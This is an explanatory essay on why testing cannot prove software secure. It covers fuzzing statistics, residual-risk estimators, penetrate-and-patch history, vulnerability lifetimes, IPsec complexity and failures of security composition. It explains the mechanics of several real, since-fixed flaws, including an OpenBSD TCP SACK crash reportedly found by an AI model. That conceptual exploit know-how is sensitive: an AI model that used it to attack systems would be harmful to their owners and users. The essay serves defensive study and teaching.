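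An attacker may find a flaw with far less effort than testing would take. In 2018 Google's OSS-Fuzz service was generating about 10 trillion test inputs a day for more than 50 projects, an average of at most 200 billion per project. If triggering a flaw required one particular 64-bit value and the fuzzer could only guess, finding it at that rate would take about 250,000 years. Someone who could read the value in the source code would need a few minutes.

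### Counting what turned up only once

The rule of three does not account for differences between clean runs. One fuzzer may have run the same few routines for a month, while another was still reaching new parts of the program every hour when the tester stopped it. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), a statistical treatment of fuzzing, uses methods from ecology to make use of this information.

Ecologists who want to know how many kinds of insect live in a rain forest catch a sample, sort it into species, and estimate how many species they have missed. Böhme applies this method to software testing by treating each test input as a captured insect and what the program did with that input, such as the path it took through the code, as the insect's species. Species that turn up only once or twice are the most informative, because a sample with many of them has probably missed many others.

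The simplest estimate of this kind is the Good-Turing estimator. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good devised it during the Second World War while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. If $f_1$ species have turned up exactly once among $n$ inputs, the estimated chance that the next input belongs to a new species is

$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

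To see why, note that if we set aside one input from the sample, its species is missing from the rest exactly when that input was the only one of its species. So the share of inputs that would have been new if they had come last is $f_1/n$. If a fuzzer has run 10 million inputs and 20 paths have turned up exactly once, the chance that the next input takes a new path is about two in a million.

Böhme applied this to fuzzing campaigns that have found no vulnerability. An input that exposed one would be the first of its species, so the chance that the next input exposes a vulnerability can't be greater than the chance that it does something new. Residual risk is his term for the chance of finding a vulnerability after a clean campaign. A client could ask for an upper limit on this risk of, say, $10^{-8}$, and the tester could estimate how many more inputs it would take to reach that limit.

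The Good-Turing estimate often sets a weaker limit on undiscovered flaws than the rule of three. In the example with 20 rare paths, it gives $20/n$, while a clean run alone gives $3/n$. But it also indicates whether the fuzzer is still finding new behavior in the program, which helps a tester decide when to stop. Böhme also used ecological methods to estimate how many species a fuzzer has yet to find. He checked some of these methods on six security-critical programs, with a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the campaigns grew longer.

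Böhme claimed that the framework provides "statistical correctness guarantees", but these cover only flaws that the fuzzer's oracle can detect and inputs that this fuzzer is likely to generate. Suppose a program rejects any file that doesn't carry the correct 64-bit checksum, a number computed from the file's contents, and a fuzzer that knows nothing about checksums runs a billion random files. Every file takes the same path to the rejection message. No path has turned up exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next file will take a new path is zero, which is very nearly right for random files. But an attacker who computes the checksum can get past the check and reach code that no test has run.

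A similar but older method, described in Anderson's *System Evaluation and Assurance*, from an earlier edition of his textbook, estimates how many flaws remain by planting some on purpose. Suppose the developers hide 100 errors in the code, and a tester finds 70 of them along with 70 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, about 30 real ones remain. Anderson added that the true number is almost always higher, because undiscovered errors are not distributed like the discovered ones. The assumption that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones is especially doubtful in security, since the flaws that survive years of testing are the ones that testers are bad at finding.

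### Fuzzers that learn

Good-Turing assumes that every input comes from the same distribution. Fuzzers guided by code coverage break this assumption by design, because each discovery changes what they try next. In 2018 Böhme found that Good-Turing estimates held up reasonably well anyway, but he later revised this view. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) showed that when a fuzzer learns, the probability of finding a particular error rises during the campaign, and the ordinary estimators substantially understate the true risk.

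Suppose a fuzzer's first billion inputs reach only the code near a program's entry point, and then it finds a way into a large new part of the program. The estimator still divides by the full billion, although the fuzzer had no chance of reaching the new code when it generated most of those inputs. This error is dangerous for security because it makes the remaining risk look smaller than it is, so the tester stops too early. Böhme and his coauthors proposed new estimators to correct for it.

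When the inputs are independent, the standard estimate tends to err the other way. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) explains this with an imaginary program. In practice, testers often count pieces of code instead of whole paths, and one input can reach many new pieces at once. After 99 runs of the program, four pieces of code have each been visited by only one run. The hundredth run enters a long unexplored branch and raises this number to 1,021. The Good-Turing estimate is then $1{,}021/100$, or about 10, which can't be a probability.

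Lee and Böhme fix this by counting the runs that reached at least one such piece of code. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, their method's typical error was about a fifth of Good-Turing's. A tester who relied on Good-Turing to decide when to stop would have wasted seven times as much time as one who relied on their method. Their method also did better with fuzzers that learn, although its mathematics still assumes a fixed distribution.

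In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) wrote that the bias learning fuzzers introduce still prevents accurate estimates of how much of a program a fuzzer could ever reach. Until somebody solves this problem, a very low estimate of residual risk from a modern fuzzer deserves some suspicion.

### What the next flaw costs

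Even if no amount of fuzzing can show that a program has no flaws left, it might make the remaining ones too hard to find. To measure how discoveries grow with effort, Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They calculated what more machines would have found by treating a long run on one machine as a shorter run on many. This leaves out the overhead of coordinating the machines, so it overestimates what they would find.

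Adding machines finds the same flaws faster, but finding additional flaws is much harder. On a set of programs with known vulnerabilities, 512 machines would need less than a minute to find what one machine had found in five hours and forty minutes. To find one more flaw in the same time, a tester might need twice as many machines, then twice as many again for the one after that.

If a random input triggers a flaw with probability $p$, a fuzzer probably won't find that flaw until it has run about $1/p$ inputs. Suppose a program has two flaws with trigger probabilities between one in a million and one in ten million, two more between one in ten million and one in a hundred million, and so on. Each tenfold increase in testing then uncovers about two more flaws. Real programs may be less regular, but Böhme and Falk found a similar pattern in most of their data.

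In their hypothetical example, Google fuzzes its software on 25,000 machines for a month and finds nothing new. It then uses 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. By their rule, an attacker with the same fuzzer and 250 million machines would find at most five more in a month. Few attackers could afford that, so heavy fuzzing is a defense against attackers who fuzz the same way. But finding those five bugs first would cost Google just as much, and an unknown number would still remain.

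The pattern is empirical and can break. For the XML library libxml2, the amount of newly reached code rose unexpectedly, and when Böhme and Falk extended the run to three months, they saw two distinct phases of growth. A tester who extrapolated from the first phase would have underestimated how much code was left to reach.

Böhme and Falk's rule also applies only to somebody who uses the same fuzzer. It can't predict how much effort an attacker needs to find flaws by reading the code, as Claude Mythos Preview did with FFmpeg.

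## Why does fixing every flaw that is found not make a system secure?

Nobody can tell how many flaws remain in a large program, but its developers can fix the ones they know about. It seems that enough testing and fixing should eventually remove them all. Programmers have good reason to expect this, because the same process turns code that barely runs into products people use every day.

### Pieces, modules and the whole

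Ferguson and Schneier reviewed a set of standards for protecting internet traffic in February 1999. In their paper, *A Cryptographic Evaluation of IPsec*, they said that virtually all software is developed by try-and-fix, or the implement-test-fix cycle. A programmer writes a small piece of code, tests it, fixes what fails and tests it again. When several pieces work, the team combines them into a larger module and tests and fixes that in the same way. The team then repeats the process with the modules until the whole program more or less does what it should.

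The cycle of testing and fixing works for functions because functional mistakes are easy to see. If a routine that sorts a list of names puts them in the wrong order, the programmer notices and, because the routine is small, knows roughly where to look. When the team later tests the module, it runs the routine again, so it will probably catch a faulty fix too. By the time of release, each function has gone through this cycle many times.

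A missing permission check doesn't cause a test to fail at any stage of the ordinary cycle of testing and repair, so nobody knows to fix it. Ferguson and Schneier were confident that writing a reasonably large program with no testing during development would produce "a completely useless program" that performed almost none of its functions correctly. They argued that software from the ordinary cycle is in the same state with respect to security.

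The comparison exaggerates somewhat, because functional tests and fuzzing do catch some security flaws, but it is fair for the kinds of flaw that the tests in the cycle aren't designed to find. An obvious remedy is to hire people to attack the system, then fix the flaws they find.

### Penetrate and patch

The US military tried this remedy early and soon came to doubt it. In 1970 a Defense Science Board task force led by Willis Ware of RAND, a research institute, reported on whether computers could safely hold classified data while serving many users at once. It thought it virtually impossible to verify that a large software system was free of errors, and it expected such systems to keep changing. It concluded that existing technology could protect classified data if every user had a clearance and every terminal and line was protected, but not if outsiders could connect.

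Two years later James Anderson (not Ross Anderson) wrote a planning study on computer security for the US Air Force. Friendly attackers known as tiger teams were then breaking into systems, and the owners were patching the holes. Anderson did not think that patching would make those systems safe against malicious users. He recommended building new ones around a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, cannot be tampered with, and is small enough to analyze and test completely.

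In 1974 Paul Karger and Roger Schell, two Air Force officers, published the results of successfully attacking Multics, an operating system whose designers had taken security unusually seriously. One of the holes was in the processor, which skipped the permission check in certain circumstances. Multics was then moving to a new computer, and their early tests on that machine found more flaws. They judged Multics much better than its contemporaries and good enough for a setting where all users had high clearances, but not for one open to untrusted users.

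Karger and Schell looked back at this work in 2002 and still agreed with its main conclusion that a system facing skilled and motivated attackers needed to be restructured around a small core that people could verify. They thought the operating systems of the time were weaker than Multics, and that governments and companies were trying without success to secure them with add-ons.

Fixing every flaw that is found does not make a system secure, because others may remain. If a tiger team finds ten flaws and the maintainers fix them, the team has learned that the system had at least ten, but little about whether there is an eleventh. If anything, finding ten easily suggests that there are more.

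### What testing removes and what it leaves

Finding and fixing flaws makes software more reliable in ordinary use, and can do so while removing only a minority of the bugs. *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) explains why.

Suppose bug number $i$ makes a random test fail with probability $E_i$. The chance that $t$ tests have all missed it is about $e^{-E_i t}$. If the developers repair each bug as soon as it causes a failure, the expected number of failures on the next test is

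$$E(t) = \sum_i E_i\, e^{-E_i t}$$

Testers soon find the common bugs, which removes them from this sum. Very rare bugs remain but add almost nothing, because each $E_i$ is tiny. After $t$ tests, most of the remaining failures come from bugs that affect roughly one test in $t$.

If a program had only one bug, the expected failure rate would eventually fall exponentially. Large systems improve more slowly. A researcher named Adams reviewed the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems and found that the failure rate fell in proportion to $1/t$. Brady and colleagues showed that a large population of bugs produces this pattern under quite general assumptions:

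$$E(t) \approx \frac{k}{t}$$

The constant $k$ depends on how good the program was at the start and how much of it the tests cover. The testers have to double the total amount of testing to halve the failure rate.

Consider a program with 9,000 bugs, 1,000 in each of nine tenfold ranges of rarity. The most common thousand each affect between one test in a thousand and one in ten thousand, the next thousand between one in ten thousand and one in a hundred thousand, and so on down to one in a trillion. At the start, testers see about 43 failures in every 100 tests. After a million tests, if every bug found is fixed perfectly, they see about 43 in every 100,000. The program has become a thousand times more reliable, but only about 3,250 bugs have been removed, and 5,750 remain. Ten times as much testing would make it another ten times more reliable and remove about 1,000 more bugs.

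Users notice the thousandfold improvement, but an attacker is more interested in whichever of the 5,750 bugs are vulnerabilities. Brady and colleagues noted that the same equations apply to any type of bug, such as those that could leak classified information, if there are enough bugs of that type.

The paper's title refers to Murphy's law because, under this model, testing removes no more bugs than it must for the program to pass its tests. Bugs outside the area the testers look at remain. Brady and colleagues said this matched their experience of software development, in which a debugging team makes rapid progress and then slows down, and a new tester who takes over the "tested" program often finds important bugs quickly.

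Ross Anderson's textbook uses rabbits to illustrate why fixing the flaws that are found can leave others in place. If snakes hunt the rabbits, natural selection favors alert ones but not fast ones. If foxes then arrive, there are still plenty of slow rabbits to catch.

### One attacker against ten million hours

In the 2001 edition of *System Evaluation and Assurance*, Anderson illustrated the argument with a contest between an attacker and a defender. Suppose a large product such as Windows 2000 has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. The attacker works for the Irish Republican Army and wants a list of informers from the British Army's computers. He has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. The defender has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the help of government laboratories, and can test for 10 million hours a year, ten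 thousand times as much.

With a million bugs to find, the attacker can expect to find one a year. The defender finds about 10,000, but the chance that they include the attacker's bug is only

$$1 - e^{-10^7/10^9} \approx 1\%$$

The attacker's bug therefore has a 99% chance of still working at the end of the year.

Anderson then supposed that the defender drafts 50,000 computer science graduates, which raises the effort to 100 million hours a year. After ten years, or a billion hours, the defender would have a chance of $1 - e^{-1}$, or 63%, of having found the attacker's bug, although Anderson wrote that the defender will find it. Reaching 99% would take about 4.6 billion hours, or 46 years.

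The attacker also keeps working during those ten years. Suppose every bug that the defender finds gets a perfect repair at once. For each bug, the chance that the attacker has found it in his 10,000 hours is $10^{-5}$, and the chance that the defender has missed it is $e^{-1}$. The attacker can therefore expect to hold

$$10^6 \times 10^{-5} \times e^{-1} \approx 3.7$$

working bugs. The chance that he has none is about 2.5%.

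This result depends on the number of bugs. If the product had only a thousand, each as hard to find as before, the attacker would need an average of a million hours, or a thousand years of work, to find one. The defender would find about ten a year. So the defender's best hope is to make the number of bugs much smaller, but finding them one at a time removes only 1% of them in a year at the original rate.

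Some repairs help much more because they remove many flaws at once. Anderson's example is the stack overflow, a memory error in which a program writes past the end of the space it has reserved. If 90% of the bugs were stack overflows and a new compiler trapped them all, the attacker would find one bug every ten years instead of one a year. Anderson said that a group of flaws like this should count as a single vulnerability in the model. In the later edition of *System Evaluation and Assurance*, he added that stack overflows had taken many years to fix, and even then not quite completely, while new types of flaw kept appearing.

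The calculation also assumes that both sides search at random. If attackers and defenders look in the same places and find the easy flaws first, the defender will find much more than 1% of the flaws the attacker finds. How much their findings overlap in practice, and whether years of repairs noticeably reduce the number of flaws, are empirical questions.

### Do the flaws run out?

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla looked for such a reduction using a vulnerability index kept by NIST. If people were using up the supply of flaws in a release, reports of new flaws in it should have become less frequent. Rescorla found no clear decline for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. He then grouped vulnerabilities by the year they entered the software. Among the groups from 1997 to 2000, only 1999 showed a clear downward trend.

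Without correcting for the biases that made the supply of flaws seem to shrink faster than it did, his best estimate was that half the flaws would be found in about two and a half years. He couldn't rule out that the search for flaws had made no difference. This is weak evidence that it made none, because the counts for single programs were small (39 for FreeBSD 4.0) and the index often recorded the affected versions poorly.

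Rescorla drew a surprising conclusion about policy. Announcing a flaw tells every attacker about it, and many machines remain unpatched for months. Let $C_{pub}$ be the cost of attacks after an announcement, $C_{priv}$ the extra cost if criminals find the flaw first and use it in secret, and $p$ the chance that they would find it at all. Announcing the flaw reduces the expected damage only if

$$p\,(C_{priv} + C_{pub}) > C_{pub}$$

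If $p$ is one half, the secret attacks would have to do more damage than the public ones. If $p$ is one in twenty, they would have to do more than 19 times as much. Rescorla thought people should put less effort into hunting for routine flaws and more into recovering from them, but he did not apply this advice to research into new types of flaw.

Two years later Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, used better data and found a decline in reports of flaws. They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority, and read old versions of its source code to find when each flaw had entered. People reported 140 vulnerabilities over seven and a half years, 87 of which were already in the version released in May 1998, where the study began. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second.

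The decline was slow, though. Half of the reported original flaws had survived at least 2.6 years after that release. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models, and the only one that fitted acceptably implied that people had found about 68% of the original flaws. If that estimate is right, roughly 40 were still undiscovered after seven and a half years, even though the system's developers cared about security more than most.

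A drop in reports can also mean that fewer people are looking. Ozment and Schechter acknowledged that they had no measure of search effort. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, the project behind the Firefox browser, and found that the number of people committing fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. A better search can increase the number of reports, as happened with OpenSSL. After Heartbleed drew attention to the project in 2014, its developers became much more active, and by the end of 2016 they had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities.

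Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. They concluded that both had become more secure, but that today's developers did not necessarily write safer code than earlier ones. Firefox's flaws were found and fixed sooner on average than OpenBSD's, perhaps because Firefox has more developers and releases several beta versions. But Firefox still had almost ten times as many vulnerabilities for its size.

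### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Governments and companies that collect zero-days in secret have better data on the attacker's side of Anderson's contest, but they rarely share it. For the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained records of more than 200 exploits, which are pieces of code that use a vulnerability to attack a system. A group they called BUSBY had collected the exploits between 2002 and 2016.

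Exploits and the vulnerabilities behind them lasted an average of 6.9 years after BUSBY's researchers found them. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Writing the exploit took a median of 22 days, so an attacker could spend about three weeks on an exploit that would, on average, work for years.

For a given collection of zero-days, a median of 5.76% became known to outsiders within a year, and 0.87% within 90 days. The annual figure is several times Anderson's 1%, so real searchers seem to find the same flaws more often than his random searchers would. Even so, about 94% of an attacker's flaws would still be unknown to outsiders after a year. Over the full 14 years, 40% became known to outsiders.

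Ablon and Bogart offered two explanations for the low overlap, and both could be true. Flaws may be so plentiful that two people rarely find the same one, or so hard to find that few people discover any. The tiny overlap between NOVA's findings and public records favors the first explanation, at least for the projects that Unit 42 chose.

The RAND figures come from a single group, whose collection may be unusual. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* also points out that the study measured how often zero-days became public, while critics of government stockpiles worry more about how often a hostile intelligence agency finds the same flaw and keeps it secret. Those secret discoveries would not appear in the data.

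Others in the trade disputed the long lifetimes. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes Brown, of the exploit firm Exodus, who put the average closer to one year and the maximum at three. The source of the exploits may explain part of the difference. Ablon and Bogart found that vulnerabilities BUSBY had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, and Exodus supplies exploits to customers. On Brown's figure, defenders do much better than in Anderson's example, but an attacker still has about a year on average to use each flaw.

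All these measurements were made before AI systems began searching for flaws in large numbers, which could change the lifetimes and the overlap.

### Repairs and new versions

The calculations so far have assumed that every repair works and does no harm. Researchers who studied security fixes to open-source projects found that 7% didn't completely fix the vulnerability and nearly 5% damaged the software in some way. Some models of software reliability allow for imperfect repairs by counting each one as removing only 0.85 of a bug. Rewriting code is riskier still. According to *System Evaluation and Assurance*, software engineers estimate that it brings back about 20% of the old bugs unless the developers have automated tests that check for them.

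A repair can also cause a worse problem than the one it solves, as when the Debian maintainer silenced a warning and made the secret keys guessable. Automated tests that developers rerun after each change can miss such faults, because they check only what developers already test. Brady and colleagues thought that these tests largely solve the problem of faulty repairs, but no such test covered the change to Debian's key generator.

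Repairs can add flaws, but new features usually add them faster. While people were finding OpenBSD's 87 original flaws, its developers introduced at least 53 more in later versions. The true number of later flaws was probably higher, because people had less time to find them.

If developers keep adding new flaws, the total may never reach zero. Suppose they add ten flaws a year, and testers find and fix a quarter of the existing ones each year. Once there are 40 flaws, testers fix ten a year while developers add ten, so the number stays at about 40 however long the work continues. To lower it, developers have to add fewer flaws or testers have to find a larger share. Reusing well-tested components helps developers add fewer flaws, but Brady and colleagues showed that the new code around the components then causes most of the failures.

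New versions also weaken the evidence from earlier reviews, which is why Schneier said that you learn little about version 1.1 from a review of version 1.0. Earlier reviews keep some value because much of the code can stay the same. In the last version of OpenBSD that Ozment and Schechter studied, 61% of the code had not changed since the first. But unchanged code can become dangerous because of changes elsewhere in the program. A reviewer who judged FFmpeg's slice marker harmless in 2009 would have been right, but the same judgment would have been wrong after the 2010 rewrite.

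## Why do complexity and interfaces make security harder to judge?

Whether a piece of code is safe depends on what the rest of the system does with it, as with FFmpeg's slice marker. The larger the system, the more there is to check.

### Counting the combinations

Ferguson and Schneier called this problem the complexity trap and wrote that "Security's worst enemy is complexity." They support this by counting how options can combine. A system with $n$ on/off options has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of options, any of which might interact in a way the designers didn't expect, and $2^n$ configurations.

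A system with 20 on/off options has 190 pairs of options and 1,048,576 configurations. With 30 options it has 435 pairs and 1,073,741,824 configurations. A reviewer who spent one minute on each configuration would need about two years for 20 options and about 2,000 years for 30.

Ferguson and Schneier concluded that both the number of security flaws and the difficulty of finding them grow much faster than the system does. An attacker needs only one flaw, so this growth favors the attacker. But their formulas count the places where a flaw could be, and many of those places contain none. For example, the choice of menu color doesn't interact with the choice of cipher.

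Ferguson and Schneier acknowledged that good designers divide a system into modules with clearly defined interfaces, so that options in one module don't affect the others. If the 30 options fall into three independent modules of ten, there are only 135 pairs to check, and 3,072 configurations instead of about a billion. This reduction depends on the modules being independent. If one option in the first module also changes how the second behaves, the reviewer has to check the second module's 1,024 configurations under both settings, for a total of 2,048. Each further dependency of this kind doubles the number again. They thought that most real systems had some of these dependencies.

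Some flaws do require a combination of options. In January 2026 the developers of OpenSSL announced one that let an attacker make a server reserve about 22 megabytes of memory per connection. According to The Hacker News' *OpenSSL HollowByte Flaw Could Freeze Server Memory with 11-Byte TLS Requests* (2026), a server was exposed only if its copy of OpenSSL included certificate compression, a compression algorithm was available, the client and server had agreed to use the feature, and the server asked its clients for certificates. Only one of the 16 on-off combinations of these conditions is vulnerable, so a tester who left any of them off would have missed the flaw.

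### Four ways to authenticate a packet

IPsec encrypts and authenticates the packets that carry data across the internet. Each packet has contents and a header with the sender's and receiver's addresses. In transport mode, IPsec protects the contents and leaves the original header in place. In tunnel mode, it puts the whole original packet inside a new one. IPsec also has two protocols. AH authenticates a packet, while ESP can encrypt it, authenticate it or do both.

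In IPsec, two machines that only need to authenticate their packets can use either AH or ESP with its encryption set to do nothing, each in transport or tunnel mode. Ferguson and Schneier considered the differences among these four options minor and found no explanation of the choices in the documentation. They recommended keeping only ESP in tunnel mode and making its authentication compulsory. They expected many administrators to know that they needed "encryption" and turn on nothing else, which would let an attacker tamper with packets.

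AH also crosses a boundary between modules, because it authenticates parts of a header that belongs to a lower network layer. Routers legitimately change some of that header's fields on the way, so anyone who writes or reviews an AH program has to know which fields can change.

A draft of the paper described an attack that depended on several choices at once. Two machines authenticate their packets with AH, using a key an administrator set by hand, and encrypt them using ESP with its own authentication turned off. IPsec does not protect against replayed packets when keys are set by hand. The machines end one session and later start another with a new encryption key but the same AH key, and the receiver happens to give both sessions the same identifying number. If an attacker resends a packet from the old session, it passes the AH check, and the receiver decrypts it with the wrong key and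 delivers the garbage to the application as authentic data.

In a point-by-point response to the draft, Stephen Kent, who co-wrote the main IPsec standards, said that the standard didn't forbid this combination but that it was unlikely in practice, because systems that negotiate their ESP keys automatically would hardly set the AH key by hand. That is a reasonable answer for the typical installation, but it's less reassuring for all installations taken together, because an attacker can look for the exceptions.

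Kent also argued that the options met different needs. A security gateway, which protects the network behind it, has to use tunnel mode, while two end machines can save space with transport mode. Authentication-only ESP takes less computing than AH. He thought even encryption without authentication was useful for something like internet telephony, where packets are small, 12 extra bytes matter, and the application may do its own checking. He conceded that one option, which let a program choose the mode for each packet, was unnecessary, and blamed the committee process.

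He also pointed out an inconsistency in his critics' position. They wanted fewer settings that administrators could get wrong, but they also wanted IPsec to allow replay protection with manually set keys. The committee had ruled that out because it feared machines using such keys would lose count of the packets they had already seen.

Kent's examples show that removing options means losing useful functions, but they don't reduce the number of interactions a reviewer has to consider. His more damaging objection was to the claim that a security review can never show a product to be secure. He thought this ignored high-assurance development, in which careful design, review and strict procedures come before any testing. The complexity trap is an argument about judging an existing system, and it is weaker for a system whose builders kept it analyzable from the start.

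Ferguson and Schneier called IPsec too complex to be secure, but also thought it was probably the best protocol of its kind available. They advised simplifying it and warned that fixing the problems they had listed would not make it secure.

### A harmless omission and an impossible crash

In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found the FFmpeg flaw, also found one in OpenBSD dating from 1998. The flaw was in the code for TCP, the protocol that most internet connections use to deliver data reliably. TCP numbers the bytes it sends so that the receiver can report which have arrived. An extension called selective acknowledgment, or SACK, lets the receiver report separate ranges of bytes.

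Carlini and colleagues explain the mechanism with a small example. A machine has sent bytes 1 to 20, and the receiver has reported receiving 1 to 10 and 15 to 20. The sender keeps a list of holes, which now has one entry, for bytes 11 to 14. When another report arrives, OpenBSD deletes any hole the report covers. If the report shows a new gap beyond the highest byte reported so far, OpenBSD adds a hole to the end of the list.

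OpenBSD checked that the end of a reported range was plausible, but not the start. This is usually harmless, because a report of bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as a report of bytes 1 to 10.

Elsewhere, the code would crash the machine if a single report both deleted the only hole and added a new one, because it would try to attach the new hole to an entry that no longer existed. This looked impossible, because the reported range has to start at or before byte 11 to delete the hole and after byte 20 to add a new one.

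This was possible because of how OpenBSD compared numbers. TCP's byte numbers have 32 bits and start again at zero after about 4.3 billion, so they form a circle, like the hours on a clock. To decide which of two numbers came first, OpenBSD in effect went the shorter way around. This gave the right answer if the numbers were less than half a circle apart, as they always are in legitimate traffic. But because of the missing check, an attacker could send a starting number from the far side of the circle.

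Suppose the circle has only 100 numbers and the attacker's range starts at 65. From 20, 65 is 45 steps forward, so it counts as after 20. From 11, it is 54 steps forward but only 46 steps backward, so it counts as before 11. The report satisfies both conditions, and the machine crashes. An attacker could remotely and repeatedly crash any OpenBSD machine that answers TCP connections.

In this example, nine starting points work, 61 to 69, and nine is also the distance from 11 to 20. If that distance were 4,000 bytes on the real circle, a random starting point would have about one chance in a million of working. A fuzzer can easily make a million attempts, but each would need an open connection with exactly one hole and a range with a plausible end.

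A reviewer could have found a good reason to leave each piece of this code alone. The comparison was correct if other code kept distant numbers out, the omission was harmless if no other code mishandled distant numbers, and the crash was unreachable if the comparison was correct. These reasons depended on one another, and nobody had checked them together.

About a thousand runs of the model over OpenBSD cost Anthropic less than $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings. OpenBSD's developers fixed the flaw on March 25, two weeks before Anthropic announced it. The fix took three lines of code, according to heise online's *OpenBSD 7.9*. The developers classed it as a reliability fix, and heise online questioned whether the flaw was as dramatic as the headlines suggested. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine, which is serious for a server but much less so than taking the machine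 over.

OpenBSD had another flaw of about the same age in its code for PPPoE, a way of logging in to an internet connection. Root.cz's *Chyba v implementaci PPP přežila v OpenBSD celých 27 let* reports that the flaw let an attacker get past the login. It entered OpenBSD in July 1999 with code from FreeBSD, a related system, which had taken the code from an outside programmer a few years earlier. In 2009 OpenBSD changed the way it reserved memory, after which the flaw could also expose data outside the intended area. OpenBSD fixed the flaw in June 2026.

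### Where one program meets another

Sometimes the components that combine badly belong to different projects, and then it's unclear whose flaw it is. OpenSSL used to reserve memory for an incoming message as soon as it had read the message's header, which gives the length. An attacker could send 11 bytes, claim that a much longer message would follow, and make the server reserve up to 131 kilobytes. When the attacker closed the connection, OpenSSL released the memory. But on many Linux systems the glibc library manages memory, and it keeps small and medium blocks for reuse instead of returning them to the operating system.

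Both programs behave reasonably here. Staff at the security company Okta found that if an attacker claimed a different length each time, glibc couldn't reuse the leftover pieces of memory, and they piled up. In one test, these pieces tied up a quarter of a 16-gigabyte server's memory, and the attack never exceeded the server's limit on connections.

OpenSSL's developers fixed this in June 2026 but didn't class it as a vulnerability. The Hacker News reports that they gave no reason, but suggests that they saw 131 kilobytes as a small, bounded amount, since every such server has to reserve some memory for each connection. Okta replied, in effect, that the server never gets the memory back. The disagreement is about the threat model. Judged as a library, OpenSSL met its obligations, but the server that ran it with glibc was open to attack.

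A Linux flaw that became public in November 2026 required both SYN cookies, a defense against floods of fake connection requests, and the spreading of incoming packets across several processor cores. According to iTnews' *Kernel-crashing NoisyTCP bug sat in Linux for 11 years*, an attacker could crash the server by exploiting a brief moment when one core was still looking up a connection. Turning off SYN cookies or handling all packets in a single queue prevents the crash, but turning off SYN cookies also removes some protection against floods.

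The result also depended on the machine. Virtual machines crashed within five seconds to two minutes, because the software that runs them can pause a processor in the middle of an operation, which gives the attacker more time. A quiet physical server took about 14 hours to crash, even under an attack tuned for it, so an afternoon of the same attack would not have revealed the flaw.

Administrators may not know which options they are using. In October 2026 Anthropic reported a flaw in Linux's support for multipath TCP, which lets one connection use several network routes. An attacker could use the flaw to run code on machines with programs that accept such connections. LWN's *Remote code execution on Linux systems with multipath TCP* adds that programs written in the language Go use multipath TCP by default, so many owners may have been exposed without knowing it, even if they had reviewed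 every setting they chose themselves.

### Two secure systems that leak when joined

Dividing a system into modules helps most if combining secure modules always produces a secure system. For secrecy, this can fail even when each module has a mathematical proof of security.

*Multilevel Security*, another chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook, gives a very small example. A device has two secret inputs, $H_1$ and $H_2$. It combines them with a string of random bits, $R$, and publishes the result, $L$. It also sends a copy of $R$ out on a secret output, $H_3$. Using $\oplus$ for the operation that gives 0 when two bits are equal and 1 when they differ,

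$$L = H_1 \oplus H_2 \oplus R, \qquad H_3 = R$$

Anyone who sees only $L$ learns nothing about the inputs, because $R$ is random and secret. Now connect the secret output $H_3$ to the secret input $H_2$. This seems safe, since it carries secret data from one secret place to another. But $H_2$ is then equal to $R$, and combining a bit with the same bit twice cancels out:

$$L = H_1 \oplus R \oplus R = H_1$$

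The device now publishes its secret input.

The mathematician Daryl McCullough found a subtler case in the late 1980s, when the US military wanted computers that could serve secret and public users at once. His paper *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988) deals with noninterference-type properties, which roughly require that secret users' actions don't affect what public users see. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) goes through McCullough's example in detail.

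Systems A and B each receive secret messages and send one secret reply to each message. A public user can send either system the command "cancel". If the system has no unanswered secret messages, it may report "nothing to cancel" or stay silent. The report is possible whether the system has received no secret messages or has received a hundred and answered them all. Silence is possible in every case. A public user therefore can't tell whether any secret messages have arrived.

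Suppose that A and B send their replies to each other as new messages, and that A also passes the "cancel" command on to B. Once a single secret message arrives, A replies to B, B replies to A, and the exchange never ends. If messages travel instantly, one of the systems then always has an unanswered message. A public user who sees both systems report "nothing to cancel" can therefore conclude that no secret message has arrived.

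McLean showed how much this could leak. Suppose each system reports half the time when it has nothing to cancel, and is fast enough to leak nothing on its own. If a hidden program on the secret side sends no messages, both reports appear 25% of the time. If it sends messages, the two reports never appear together. The program can use this difference to send about a sixth of a bit per attempt, and can leak a secret file by repeating the process.

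McLean traced the problem to feedback, in which each system's output affects the other's input. McCullough's property still holds if two systems run side by side, or if one passes its output to the other and gets nothing back. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference still holds when systems are connected without feedback, and gave a method for preserving it when there is feedback.

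Researchers also found stronger properties that feedback doesn't break. One is restrictiveness, which McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, described as an answer to his own earlier result. McLean proposed a simpler one called separability, which requires that any history of secret events be possible alongside any history of public events. This is demanding because public events then can't affect secret ones at all, which would rule out, for instance, sending a log of public users' activity to a secret auditor.

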